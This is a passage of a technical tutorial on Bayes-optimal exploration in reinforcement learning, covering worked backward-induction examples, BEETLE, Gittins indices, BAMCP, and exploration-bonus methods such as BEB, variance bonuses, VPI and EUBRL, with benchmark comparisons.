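The same scheme works for priors without a closed-form posterior. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) uses the complete history as the hyper-state and leaves the posterior implicit. This covers cases such as the road with success probability p², but it treats two histories with the same counts as different hyper-states.

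### Solving the road problem backwards

The traveller knows that the other road's mean reward is 0.55, so her belief is just the pair of counts for the unknown road. We can therefore write her hyper-state at the fork as this belief and the number of journeys left, and work backwards from the last journey, when she takes whichever road has the higher mean. With two journeys left, each road is worth its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the belief it leads to. The table shows the results for the beliefs that matter.

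| Journeys left | Belief | Known road first | Unknown road first | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.55 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | (1, 1) or (2, 2) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.55 | 0.333 | 0.55 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1.217 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.10 | 1.108 | 1.108 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1.10 | 0.883 | 1.10 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1.658 | 1.725 | 1.725 |

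The entry 1.35 is for belief (2, 1), where the unknown road gives an average reward of 2/3. With probability 2/3 the trip is good and leads to belief (3, 1), worth 0.75 on the last journey. Otherwise it leads to (2, 2), where she goes back to the known road, worth 0.55. The sum is 0.667 + 0.5 + 0.183 = 1.35. The same calculation gives the bottom entry, 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.725.

The best plan is to take the unknown road first, stay on it until the first bad trip, and then take the known road for the rest. A traveller who acts on the posterior mean never leaves the known road and earns 1.650. The best plan earns 0.075 more on average, which is the value of information in this problem. Taking the unknown road first lowers the expected reward of that trip by 0.05. But half the time the trip is good, and the remaining two trips are then worth 1.35 instead of 1.10, an average gain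 of 0.125.

She loses most of that gain if she waits. If she takes the known road first and explores on the second journey, she earns 1.658, just 0.008 more than if she never explored, because only one journey is left to use what she learns.

The optimal plan can still miss the better road. After one bad trip the traveller gives up on the unknown road, even though there is still a 20% chance that p is above 0.55, because with only two journeys left, trying it again would lower her expected total reward. Her Bayesian regret is 1.954 − 1.725 = 0.229.

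### Why no exploration bonus is needed

In *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) identify the source of exploration by comparing two versions of the Bellman equation. In the first, the value on the right-hand side uses the updated belief, as above. In the second, it uses the current belief. The second version describes the agent that acts on the posterior mean, which updates its beliefs when data come in but ignores these future updates when it plans. Since the equations differ only in that belief, all of the incentive to explore comes from using the updated one.

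Looking ahead to updated beliefs can never lower the expected value. A fixed plan has an expected total reward in each possible MDP, and its value under a belief is the average of those totals weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. V is the largest of these linear functions at each belief. This makes V convex, meaning that the average of V at two beliefs is at least V at the belief halfway between them. The agent's possible next beliefs average out to its present one, so the average value after an observation is at least the value without it.

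The two journeys after the first trip are worth 1.35 if that trip, taken on the unknown road, is good and 1.10 if it is bad, an average of 1.225. Without the observation, they would be worth 1.108. The observation therefore adds 0.117 to the expected future reward. This exceeds the 0.05 of expected reward given up on the first trip, so the unknown road is the better choice.

The gain is zero when no possible observation would change the plan. If the known road had a reward of 0.99, even two good trips on the unknown road would raise the traveller's estimate of it only to 0.75. A fixed novelty bonus would still reward exploration in this case.

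The answer also depends on how many journeys are left. At belief (1, 1) with one journey left, the traveller is indifferent between the roads if the known road's reward is 0.5, which is her estimate for the unknown road. With two journeys left that reward is 0.556, and with three it is 0.591. If the known road's reward were 0.57, exploring would be worthwhile with three journeys left but not with two.

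### How many beliefs there are

The road problem is easy because it has one unknown number. Over K journeys the traveller can hold at most (K + 1)(K + 2)/2 different beliefs, about half a million for a thousand journeys, and a laptop can work through those in moments. With a full table of unknown transition probabilities there are S²A counters. The number of ways to spread t observed transitions over them is

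$$\binom{t+S^2A-1}{t}.$$

With two states and two actions there are eight counters, and at most 19,448 tables are possible after ten steps. With five states and two actions there are fifty counters, and the same limit is about 63 billion tables. From a fixed start state, an agent can choose any of A actions and then see any of S next states at each step, so there are $(SA)^t$ histories after t steps. The number of beliefs it can reach is at most the smaller of the number of tables and the number of histories.

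| Steps | Histories, S = 2, A = 2 | Count tables, S = 2, A = 2 | Histories, S = 5, A = 2 | Count tables, S = 5, A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 792 | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 19,448 | 10 billion | 63 billion |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 888,030 | 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

In the larger problem, the tables outnumber the histories for the first steps because most tables cannot occur. The observed transitions must form a path, so an agent cannot count a departure from a state it has never visited. Even in the small problem, an unbroken run of ten steps from a fixed start can reach only 4,625 of the 19,448 tables.

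Duff and Barto describe this growth as exponential in the horizon and call it "the problem of the expanding grid", a phrase from Bellman. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues likewise put the number of reachable hyper-states at $S^t$. Both descriptions fit the tree of possible histories. If the planner merges histories with equal counts, the growth for fixed S and A is polynomial in t, with an exponent of S²A − 1. With two actions, merging helps for two states, where the exponent is 7, but is of little use for five states, where it is 49.

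One way to shrink the problem is to allow only a short list of candidate MDPs, so that a belief is one probability per candidate. The planner in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) rounds these probabilities to a finite grid. With M candidates and X hyper-states on the grid, backward induction takes on the order of X·A·S·M·T operations. X is still the obstacle, because ten candidates with probabilities in steps of 0.1 give 92,378 beliefs for each physical state, and steps of 0.01 give about four trillion.

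Arumugam and Singh also note that a planner can stop tracking beliefs once the agent is certain which MDP it is in. From then on, the best policy is the ordinary optimal policy for that MDP, which the planner can compute in advance. They define the information horizon as the number of steps needed to reach this certainty under every policy, which is a strict requirement. If the traveller knows that p is either 0 or 1, one trip on the unknown road reveals which. But a traveller who always takes the known road never learns p, so the information horizon is infinite even though the problem is easy to solve.

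*MOMDPs* (Chades, Carwardine and colleagues, 2021) studies conservation problems in which one of finitely many models is true and the manager does not know which, with an application to a population of the threatened Gouldian finch in Australia. It shows that planning over a finite horizon in this setting is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem quickly.

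The result concerns only the hardest instances. Emma Brunskill reports that the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed efficiently for many problems with a finite set of possible worlds, and that in her experiments it clearly outperformed a leading algorithm with guarantees on how fast it learns. The difficulty comes from long, ambiguous histories, but when the candidate worlds differ enough, a few observations rule out most of them.

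### The optimal value as a set of polynomials

Enumeration treats each belief as a separate point, although neighbouring beliefs have similar values. Poupart and colleagues looked for a formula that covers all beliefs. They treated the unknown MDP as a partially observable one, in which the agent sees the physical state but not the transition probabilities θ, which never change. Earlier work had shown that the optimal value in such a problem is the upper envelope of a set of functions, meaning that it equals the largest of them at each belief. Each function gives one plan's expected total reward in every possible MDP, and its value at a belief is its average under that belief. Nobody had found a convenient form for these functions until Poupart and colleagues proved that they are polynomials in θ.

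The traveller's functions are short enough to write out. Never leaving the known road earns 1.65 whatever p is. Always taking the unknown road earns 3p. The best plan from the previous pages, which stays on the unknown road until the first bad trip, earns

$$1.1+0.45\,p+0.45\,p^2+p^3.$$

Under the flat prior, the averages of p, p² and p³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so always taking the known road is worth 1.65, always taking the unknown road is worth 1.5, and the plan with the cubic value is worth 1.725. At belief (1, 2) the cubic plan is worth only 1.425, and the known road is best. At (3, 1) always taking the unknown road is best, at 2.25 against 2.21 for the cubic plan. To evaluate a plan at a new belief, the agent needs only a few moments of a Dirichlet distribution, which have closed forms.

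The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the only function is zero. Suppose the functions $\alpha_{s'}$ for the remaining steps are polynomials. A plan that starts one step earlier with action a then has the function

$$\alpha_s(\theta)=\sum_{s'}\theta_{s,a,s'}\big[r(s,a)+\alpha_{s'}(\theta)\big].$$

Multiplying a polynomial by one of the unknown probabilities raises an exponent by one, and a sum of polynomials is a polynomial.

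The same formula shows why the exact solution is impractical to compute. It adds up S polynomials, so each step backwards multiplies the number of terms by about S. With five states and 30 steps, one function can have up to 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, terms before the planner combines equal ones. The number of functions grows even faster. Each new function combines one action with one old function for each of the S possible next states, so N old functions per state produce up to A·Nˢ new ones, where the exponent s is the number of states. With two actions and five states, the maximum grows from 1 to 2, then 64, then 2.1 billion in three steps.

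Poupart and colleagues' algorithm, BEETLE (Bayesian Exploration Exploitation Tradeoff in LEarning), reduces both kinds of growth. It first simulates a default or random policy to collect pairs of state and belief that an agent might reach, and computes the best function only at those pairs. After each backward step, it closely approximates the new polynomial with a fixed set of basis functions, which are products of powers of the unknown probabilities, like the Dirichlet densities. Each polynomial then becomes a short list of coefficients, and each backward step becomes a few matrix multiplications that can be prepared in advance. All of this happens before the agent acts. While acting, the agent only updates its counts and looks up an action, which took less than 0.3 seconds.

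They tested BEETLE on two problems. In the first, the agent moves along a chain of five states. One action moves it forward for no reward until the last state, where the same action earns 10 each time. The other action returns it to the start and earns 2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and takes the action it did not choose. In the second problem, a system prompts people with cognitive disabilities as they wash their hands and must learn how each person behaves. The table shows total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, for BEETLE and for an agent that re-solves the posterior-mean MDP at every step.

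| Problem | Unknown numbers | Optimum if the MDP were known | Posterior mean | BEETLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one slip probability | 1 | 3677 | 3642 | 3650 |
| Chain, one slip probability per action | 2 | 3677 | 3257 | 3648 |
| Chain, all transitions unknown | 40 | 3677 | 3078 | 1754 |
| Handwashing | 4 | 1153 | 1133 | 1146 |
| Handwashing | 8 | 1153 | 991 | 1082 |
| Handwashing, all transitions unknown | 270 | 1083 | 297 | 385 |

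With a single slip probability, every action gives the same information, so exploration has no value and the posterior-mean agent is optimal. With one probability per action, exploration matters, and BEETLE earns almost 400 more than the posterior-mean agent. With 40 unknowns, BEETLE earns little more than half as much as that agent. The posterior-mean agent solves an MDP for its current belief, whereas BEETLE has to prepare a single policy that covers every belief that might arise, using 200 basis functions. A third method, which replaced each unknown row with 100 grid points, ran out of memory on both fully unknown problems. For the ten rows of the chain, the grid would have had 5 × 100¹⁰ states.

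Better prior knowledge helped, though not steadily. Poupart and colleagues added imagined transitions to each row of the fully unknown chain in the true proportions. BEETLE earned 3453 with 10 per row, 2034 with 20, and 3656 with 30. The dip suggests that the quality of the approximation depends a good deal on which beliefs and basis functions the algorithm selects. The exact form of the value function is therefore most useful when the designer can reduce the unknowns to a few. Most later methods used tree search from the current belief, or exploration bonuses, instead of computing a complete policy.

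### The Gittins index

One large family of problems can be solved exactly with moderate computation. A bandit, whose actions are called arms, has no physical state, so its hyper-state consists only of beliefs, as Duff and Barto stress. Suppose the traveller faces ten unknown roads instead of one, all starting from the same fork, and consider up to 100 trips on each. Each road then has 5,151 possible beliefs, and the ten together have 5,151¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, combinations.

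In the 1970s John Gittins proved that the agent does not need to consider the combinations. It can give each arm a number that depends only on its belief about that arm, and always pick the arm with the largest number. The theorem assumes that the arms are independent, that an arm changes only when the agent picks it, and that the agent acts forever with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much. We can read γ as the probability that there will be another journey, so with γ = 0.9 the traveller makes ten journeys on average.

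The number is now called the Gittins index. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, define it by comparing the arm with a fixed alternative of known value. The index is the level of the alternative at which the agent is indifferent between trying the arm and settling for the alternative. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) expresses the same idea as the smallest charge per play at which a player would be equally happy to withdraw. The traveller's figures of 0.5, 0.556 and 0.591 are indices of this kind for one, two and three journeys. In the discounted problem, the index is

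$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\big]},$$

where τ is a rule for when to stop playing the arm, based on what it has paid so far. The index is thus the best average reward per unit of discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve.

For the unknown road at belief (1, 1) with γ = 0.9, stopping after one trip gives a ratio of 0.5. Making a second trip only if the first was good gives 0.8/1.45 = 0.552, and continuing until the first bad trip gives 0.677. The best rule, which also continues after a bad trip if there have been enough good ones, gives about 0.703. This is the road's index, so the traveller should try the unknown road if the known one gives a reward of less than 0.703 per trip. After one bad trip, the index falls to about 0.50. If the known road's reward is 0.55, she then switches to it permanently.

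If ten roads start from the same prior, a planner can use one table of 5,151 indices for all of them. Scully and Terenin report that the best current algorithm for a chain with finitely many states takes less than cubic time in the number of states. Infinite chains are still difficult, and a planner has to cut them off or approximate them.

A different kind of search problem in their tutorial shows what the index adds to a one-step calculation. An agent can keep one prize. It has an open box worth 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two others. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, the first would be better, with an expected improvement of 1 against 0.6. The indices are 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so the index rule opens the second box first and opens the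 first only if the second is empty. This earns 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for the opposite order. The larger but less likely prize is worth checking first because the other box remains available as a fallback, which the one-step calculation leaves out.

The Gittins index can be very simple when rewards are Gaussian. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) applies it to evaluating language models, where each test has a cost. Adding a constant to both an arm's posterior mean and the alternative raises the value of continuing by that constant. The index is therefore the posterior mean plus an offset that depends only on how many tests the arm has had. The evaluator computes in advance one list of offsets for each kind of arm and needs no planning during the tests.

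The theorem depends on each of its conditions. Under a fixed deadline, a journey on one road also uses up time for all the others, so the unused roads change too. The traveller's three-journey indices are exact only because her alternative is a road with a known reward. If snow in the valley affects several roads, a journey on one changes the beliefs about the others, so no road has its own index. Scully and Terenin call the theorem fragile for such reasons, although index rules often perform well when its conditions fail.

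An MDP with several physical states breaks the condition in another way, because each action also moves the agent. Suppose the unknown road leads to a town with two more unknown roads. A trip along the first road is worth more if the roads beyond it might be good, and the traveller can learn about those only from that town. Her willingness to explore at the fork therefore depends on her beliefs about every row she might reach afterwards, so she must again plan over the joint table of counts.

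## How can Bayes-optimal planning be approximated?

An agent only needs the best action for its current belief, and it can look for one by simulating what might happen next. Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 1999, does this for any MDP that a program can simulate. From the current state, it simulates each of the A actions B times, then repeats this from every state it reaches, down to depth d. It then applies the Bellman equation backwards through the resulting tree. In a BAMDP, the nodes of the tree are hyper-states. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of hyper-states, but the tree has about (AB)^d nodes. With four actions, five samples of each and a depth of ten, that is about ten trillion.

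Later methods grow only part of the tree. *Learning is planning* (Asmuth and Littman, 2012) presents BFS3, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every node. Each simulated run takes the action with the highest upper bound, then moves to the next state with the largest gap between its bounds, weighted by how often that state was sampled. Bellman backups along the path then tighten the bounds. Asmuth and Littman prove that, with high probability, BFS3 acts nearly Bayes-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. The proof assumes that a limited search would be accurate if it used the true MDP. They call this premise "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable", because in the worst case the number of runs must grow as A^d, where A is the number of actions and d is the search depth. With four actions and five samples of each, 500 runs of depth 15 can take three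 million simulated transitions per decision. For each transition, BFS3 draws an MDP from the posterior at an imagined belief, which is slow unless the prior is conjugate.

### Drawing one MDP per simulation

BAMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning), which Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) introduced in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, avoids these repeated draws. Each simulation has four steps:

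1. Draw one MDP from the agent's current posterior.
2. Walk down the tree from the current hyper-state, using the drawn MDP to generate every next state. At a node h, take the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

where Q(h,a) is the average return of action a so far, N(h) and N(h,a) count the earlier simulations, and w is a constant.

3. On reaching a hyper-state that is not yet in the tree, add it and continue with a simple default policy until further rewards are too heavily discounted to matter.
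4. At each node on the path, update the average Q with the discounted reward collected from there on.

When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. It observes the real outcome, updates its posterior and starts a new search.

The square-root term in step 2 keeps the search from settling on one action too early. Suppose that after 100 simulations the known road has an average of 1.60 from 40 tries and the unknown road has 1.70 from 60. With w = 3, the scores are 2.62 and 2.53, so the next simulation tries the known road although its average is lower. Half the time, the default policy in step 3 picks the action with the highest value, as estimated from the agent's real experience. Otherwise it picks a random action.

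The value of exploring comes entirely from future belief updates, but no step inside a simulation updates a belief. Guez and colleagues prove that the updates happen implicitly, through the selection of simulations that reach each node. Suppose many simulations draw p from the traveller's flat prior and take the unknown road. Half of them reach the good town, and a simulation with p = 0.9 is nine times as likely to get there as one with p = 0.1. Among the simulations that arrive, p therefore follows the belief (2, 1), with mean 2/3. If they all take the unknown road again, two thirds of them reach the good town again, which is the probability in the BAMDP.

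The proof repeats this argument from node to node. If the MDPs drawn by the simulations at a node follow the posterior for its history, then the MDPs of the simulations that go on to a particular next state follow that posterior reweighted by the probability each MDP gives to the transition. By Bayes' rule, this is the posterior for the longer history. The argument requires that the action chosen at a node not depend on the MDP drawn for the current simulation. If a simulation could use its own p to choose the road, simulations with a low p would take the known road, and the rest would make the unknown road look better than it is.

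BAMCP also reduces computation through what Guez and colleagues call lazy sampling, drawing each row of the transition model only when a simulation needs it. A full draw for 100 states and 10 actions has 1,000 rows, but a simulation of 50 steps uses at most 50 of them. If the rows depend on one another, BAMCP draws each one conditional on those it has already drawn. In the maze described below, lazy sampling made planning 35 times faster.

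As the number of simulations grows, a growing share of them follow the best action at each node, and the averages approach the values in the BAMDP. The suggested condition for convergence is that w exceeds the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 20 times the largest reward at the experiments' discount of 0.95. Guez and colleagues used w = 3 throughout and report similar results for values between 0.5 and 5.

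### How well does BAMCP do?

The table compares the total reward of BAMCP and several earlier methods on four problems. The double loop has nine states and deterministic moves. The two grids each have a single rewarding cell opposite the start, and moves sometimes fail. In the maze, which has 264 states, the agent collects up to three flags and brings them to a goal. Rewards are totaled over 1,000 steps for the double loop and the smaller grid, 2,000 for the larger grid and 20,000 for the maze.

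| Method | Double loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 241 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| BEB | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 185 |
| Value of information, model-free | 326 | – | – | 818 |

SBOSS, by Castro and Precup, samples several MDPs from the posterior and merges them into one, in which the agent can use whichever sampled MDP is best for it in each state. BEB plans in the posterior-mean MDP with a bonus for rarely tried actions. The scores in the last row come from earlier publications that gave no planning times. The other methods were limited to 0.25 seconds of planning per step in the double loop, 1 second in the grids and 1.5 seconds in the maze. At 1.5 seconds per step, a single maze run takes more than eight hours.

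BAMCP's advantage is small in the double loop and large in the maze and the 10 × 10 grid. The other algorithms also needed a different parameter setting for each problem, and the table reports their results with the best settings. More computation did not always help them. With more draws, SBOSS became too optimistic and explored too much. BFS3 struggled in the maze because every reward is many steps away. Until its search tree reaches that depth everywhere, all its upper bounds remain too high, even if one simulation has found a solution. In BAMCP, a successful simulation immediately raises the averages along its path.

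These scores are rewards in particular environments, and the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises the average over the prior, need not have the highest score in any one of them. Comparing BAMCP's choices with Gittins indices tests Bayes-optimality more directly. Guez and colleagues had BAMCP choose between an arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain arm, at many different beliefs and with γ = 0.95. It converged slowly where the index of the uncertain arm was close to 0.5. At belief (17, 19), for example, the index is 0.5044, so the uncertain arm is the right choice even though its mean is 0.47. But the two choices have values of 10.088 and 10.084, so choosing the wrong arm there loses less than 0.05% of the value.

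BAMCP is most useful when the posterior has no closed form. In one experiment, the agent walks on an infinite grid where each column i has an unknown number $p_i$, each row j has an unknown number $q_j$, and a cell holds a reward with probability $p_iq_j$. Sampling from this posterior requires Markov chain Monte Carlo. BAMCP runs the chain only at the root of the search tree, whereas BFS3 would need it at every node. Over 50 grids drawn from the prior, BAMCP earned more reward when it had more time to plan.

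BAMCP inherits the weaknesses of its upper-confidence rule. It has no guarantee for a finite number of simulations, and if the best plan begins with a long stretch of low rewards, the search can miss it for a long time. The rule was also designed for agents that lose real reward while they learn, whereas mistakes in simulation lose no real reward.

A standard BAMCP tree also does not record progress through a task with several stages. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, study tasks such as visiting three places in a given order, and add to each hyper-state a marker for how much of the task the agent has completed. On a 10 × 10 grid with slippery moves, their agent completed the three-place task in 99.8% of test runs after 75 training episodes, compared with 7.8% for standard BAMCP after the same training. A model-free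 method that also tracks progress reached 99.5% after 125 episodes. Hau and Abate's agent also received an extra reward for partial progress. Without that reward, it succeeded in fewer than 6% of runs after 75 episodes and needed 175 to converge.

Running time remains a limit. Each BAMCP simulation uses the counts left by earlier ones, so it is hard to run many at once. *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, a doctoral thesis from Delft (de Vries, 2026), instead uses sequential Monte Carlo planners, which advance many simulated trajectories together and regularly replace poor ones with copies of better ones. These planners suit graphics processors, and de Vries reports that performance improves faster with additional planning, in terms of both data and running time, than with earlier methods.

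### Adding a bonus to the posterior-mean MDP

Planning in the posterior-mean MDP is fast but leaves out the value of learning. A simple remedy is to raise the reward of actions the agent has rarely tried. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, call their version the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB). It assumes known rewards between 0 and 1 and Dirichlet rows, and solves

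$$\tilde V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{1+C_{s,a}}+\sum_{s'}\frac{c_{s,a,s'}}{C_{s,a}}\,\tilde V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

The counts on the right-hand side stay fixed, so ordinary backward induction is enough.

The form of the bonus follows from how little one observation can change a row. When a transition to state j adds one to its counter, the mean of entry j rises by $(1-m_j)/(C+1)$ and the other entries fall by the same amount in total. The entries therefore change by at most 2/(C + 1) altogether. The next H steps are worth at most H, so a change of that size shifts their expected value by at most 2H/(C + 1). Over H steps this suggests a total gain of at most 2H²/(C + 1). Kolter and Ng prove that with β = 2H² the value computed with the bonus is never below the Bayes-optimal value. Once C exceeds 4H³/ε, the bonus adds at most ε/2 over H steps, and the agent can stop updating that row.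 They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, BEB is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but

$$O\Big(\frac{SAH^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}\Big)$$

steps.

The bound and the recommended β are much larger than needed in practice. For the five-state chain on which Poupart and colleagues tested BEETLE, with H = 6 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 47 million steps, ignoring the logarithmic factor and the hidden constant, and the theoretical β is 72. Kolter and Ng found β = 2.5 best, and with that value the agent learned well within 5,000 steps.

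The traveller's problem shows why β is hard to set. At belief (1, 1), the unknown road is worth 0.5 + β/3 to a BEB agent, so it explores if β is above 0.15. After one good and one bad trip, the belief is (2, 2) and the road is worth 0.5 + β/5, so the agent returns to the known road only if β is below 0.25. Any β between 0.15 and 0.25 reproduces the Bayes-optimal plan for three journeys. With a single journey, an agent with the same β still takes the unknown road, although it has no later journey in which to use what it learns. The theoretical β is at least 8, and an agent with β = 8 never leaves the unknown road. It earns 1.5 on average over three journeys, less than if it had never explored.

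### Close to Bayes-optimal, or close to the true optimum

Kolter and Ng compare their agent with the Bayes-optimal policy. Most other guarantees of this kind compare the agent with the optimal policy of the true MDP. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in MDPs) if it falls noticeably short of that policy on only a polynomial number of steps. An agent can meet either guarantee without meeting the other.

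Suppose the traveller's journeys never end, with γ = 0.9, and the true p is 0.95. There is a 5% chance that her first trip on the unknown road is bad, after which, following the Gittins index, she takes the known road forever. Each choice of the known road is then Bayes-optimal, but loses 0.40 compared with the true optimum.

Kolter and Ng prove that an algorithm cannot be PAC-MDP if its bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. Their example has an uncertain arm that pays 1 with probability 3/4 and a known arm that pays slightly less than 3/4. After n tries, the average payoff of the uncertain arm typically differs from 3/4 by about 0.43/√n. A bonus of β/n eventually becomes too small to cover an error of that size. With probability above 15%, the agent then prefers the known arm and never tries the uncertain one again. For β = 2.5, the proof gives a small but permanent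 loss of about 0.02 per play.

MBIE-EB, the PAC-MDP algorithm closest to BEB, uses a bonus of β/√n. After 100 visits, this is 0.1β, while BEB's bonus is about 0.01β. The slower decline protects against unlucky early samples in any MDP, but it leads to more exploration than most priors justify.

### Measuring uncertainty with the whole posterior

Visit counts measure uncertainty well only if the rows are independent. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* instead takes the bonus from the posterior itself:

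$$\beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a)+\beta_P\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2_P(s'|s,a)},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the posterior standard deviation of the mean reward and $\sigma^2_P$ is the posterior variance of each transition probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, an unknown quantity lies more than k standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². A large enough bonus therefore covers the error of the posterior mean, and the agent's value estimate is at least the true optimum with high probability. If it nevertheless earns much less than it expects, it must be visiting pairs about which it still has something to learn, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

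For Dirichlet rows the square root is at most $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, so the method behaves much like MBIE-EB. For a prior over deterministic MDPs, one visit to a state-action pair removes all uncertainty about it and the bonus becomes zero. The method's theorem concerns the true MDP, drawn at random from the prior, although Asmuth and Littman describe the method as near Bayes-optimal. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that BEB reaches its own target faster.

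The bonus helps most when one observation gives information about many states. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, who proposed it, tested it on Hunt the Wumpus, a game in a 4 × 4 cave with a monster in an unknown cell and hidden pits. The agent smells the monster and feels a breeze from pits in neighbouring cells. It has one arrow, earns 1 for killing the monster and gets only one life in each cave. The table shows the average reward per game, and total rewards over 1,000 steps in the chain and in a problem with two loops.

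| Agent | Chain | Two loops | Wumpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 | 0.266 |
| Bonus of order 1/n (BEB) | 3,430 | 386 | 0.293 |
| Bonus of order 1/√n (MBIE-EB) | 3,462 | – | 0.291 |
| Variance bonus | 3,465 | – | 0.508 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 | – |

In the chain, where the rows are independent, the three older bonuses perform equally well within the margin of error. In the cave, only the variance bonus does much better than no bonus. BOSS, the predecessor of SBOSS, scored just 0.183 because it could assume whichever cave suited it, so it shot its arrow on the first step as if the monster were straight ahead. BFS3 scored 0.267 in the same game with 500 simulated runs per step, 0.358 with 1,000 and 0.499 with 5,000. A tuned bonus thus matched a long search, although the best weight $\beta_P$ was only 0.24, far below what the theorem requires. The agent was still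 not optimal, as it sometimes kept looking for pits after locating the monster.

### The value of perfect information

A bonus can also measure directly how much an observation might improve the agent's choices. Dearden and colleagues ask what the agent would gain if it learned the exact value $q_a$ of an action a. Let $\bar q_1$ be the highest expected value of any action and $\bar q_2$ the second highest. Information about an action that looks inferior helps only if its true value turns out to exceed $\bar q_1$. Information about the action that looks best helps only if its true value turns out to be below $\bar q_2$. The expected gain, called the value of perfect information (VPI), is therefore

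$$\mathrm{VPI}(a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\bar q_2-q_a,\,0)\big] & \text{if } a \text{ looks best},\\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(q_a-\bar q_1,\,0)\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[q_a]+\mathrm{VPI}(a)$. When the agent is sure of the values, $\mathrm{VPI}(a)$ is zero. To estimate both terms, Dearden and colleagues sample several MDPs from the posterior, solve each one and average the results.

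Under the flat prior, the VPI of the traveller's unknown road is the average of max(p − 0.55, 0), which is 0.101. The road's expected reward is only 0.05 below the known road's, so she explores. After one bad trip, the VPI is 0.030 and the road's expected reward plus VPI is 0.364, which is below 0.55, so she goes back to the known road. Both choices are Bayes-optimal. At belief (2, 2), however, the sum is 0.5 + 0.071 = 0.571, so she takes the unknown road on her last journey, when the information has no further use. This error lowers her expected total reward from 1.725 to 1.717.

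VPI assumes that a single try reveals the action's value exactly, so it overstates how much the agent learns from one observation. It also counts the gain only once, although an agent with many journeys left would use it many times. The first error makes VPI too high and the second makes it too low, and which one is larger depends on the problem.

### Replacing the reward estimate

In all the bonus methods so far, the reward estimate keeps its full weight, even when it rests on almost no data. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) gives the estimate less weight while the agent is uncertain. If U(s,a) measures the agent's uncertainty about a pair and u(s,a) = U(s,a)/U_max is that uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum, the agent plans in the posterior-mean MDP with the reward

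$$(1-u)\,\hat r(s,a)+u\,U(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the posterior mean reward. At u = 1 the estimate has no influence. As data accumulate, u approaches 0 and the agent acts on the estimate alone. U is a weighted sum of the uncertainty about the row and about the reward, measured by a standard deviation or by the information that a new observation would provide.

Ma and Lee analyse an endless run with discount γ. For a broad class of priors, including Dirichlet rows with Gaussian rewards of known noise, they prove that the regret grows as slowly as any algorithm can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, once the run is long enough. The number of clearly suboptimal steps also matches the best possible rate when the required accuracy is high. Both results compare the method with the optimal policy for the true MDP, not with the Bayes-optimal policy. Ma and Lee also show that the method can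 fail under a normal-gamma reward prior, because if the observed rewards are all identical, the estimated noise shrinks and the uncertainty disappears too quickly. In another example, a confident but wrong prior keeps the agent on the worse of two arms forever.

The experiments nevertheless use the normal-gamma prior because it adapts to how noisy the rewards are. EUBRL's lead in the chain is smaller than the margin of error. It earned 395 in the two loops. BAMCP takes far more computation and earned 387.6 on the double loop, which has the same number of states and actions. The differences are larger on problems with distant rewards, such as DeepSea, an N × N grid with its only large reward in the far corner and a small penalty for each step towards it. In a noisy version of DeepSea, a more exploratory variant of EUBRL solved every instance in all 20 runs, while BEB learned more slowly and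 posterior sampling scaled poorly with grid size.

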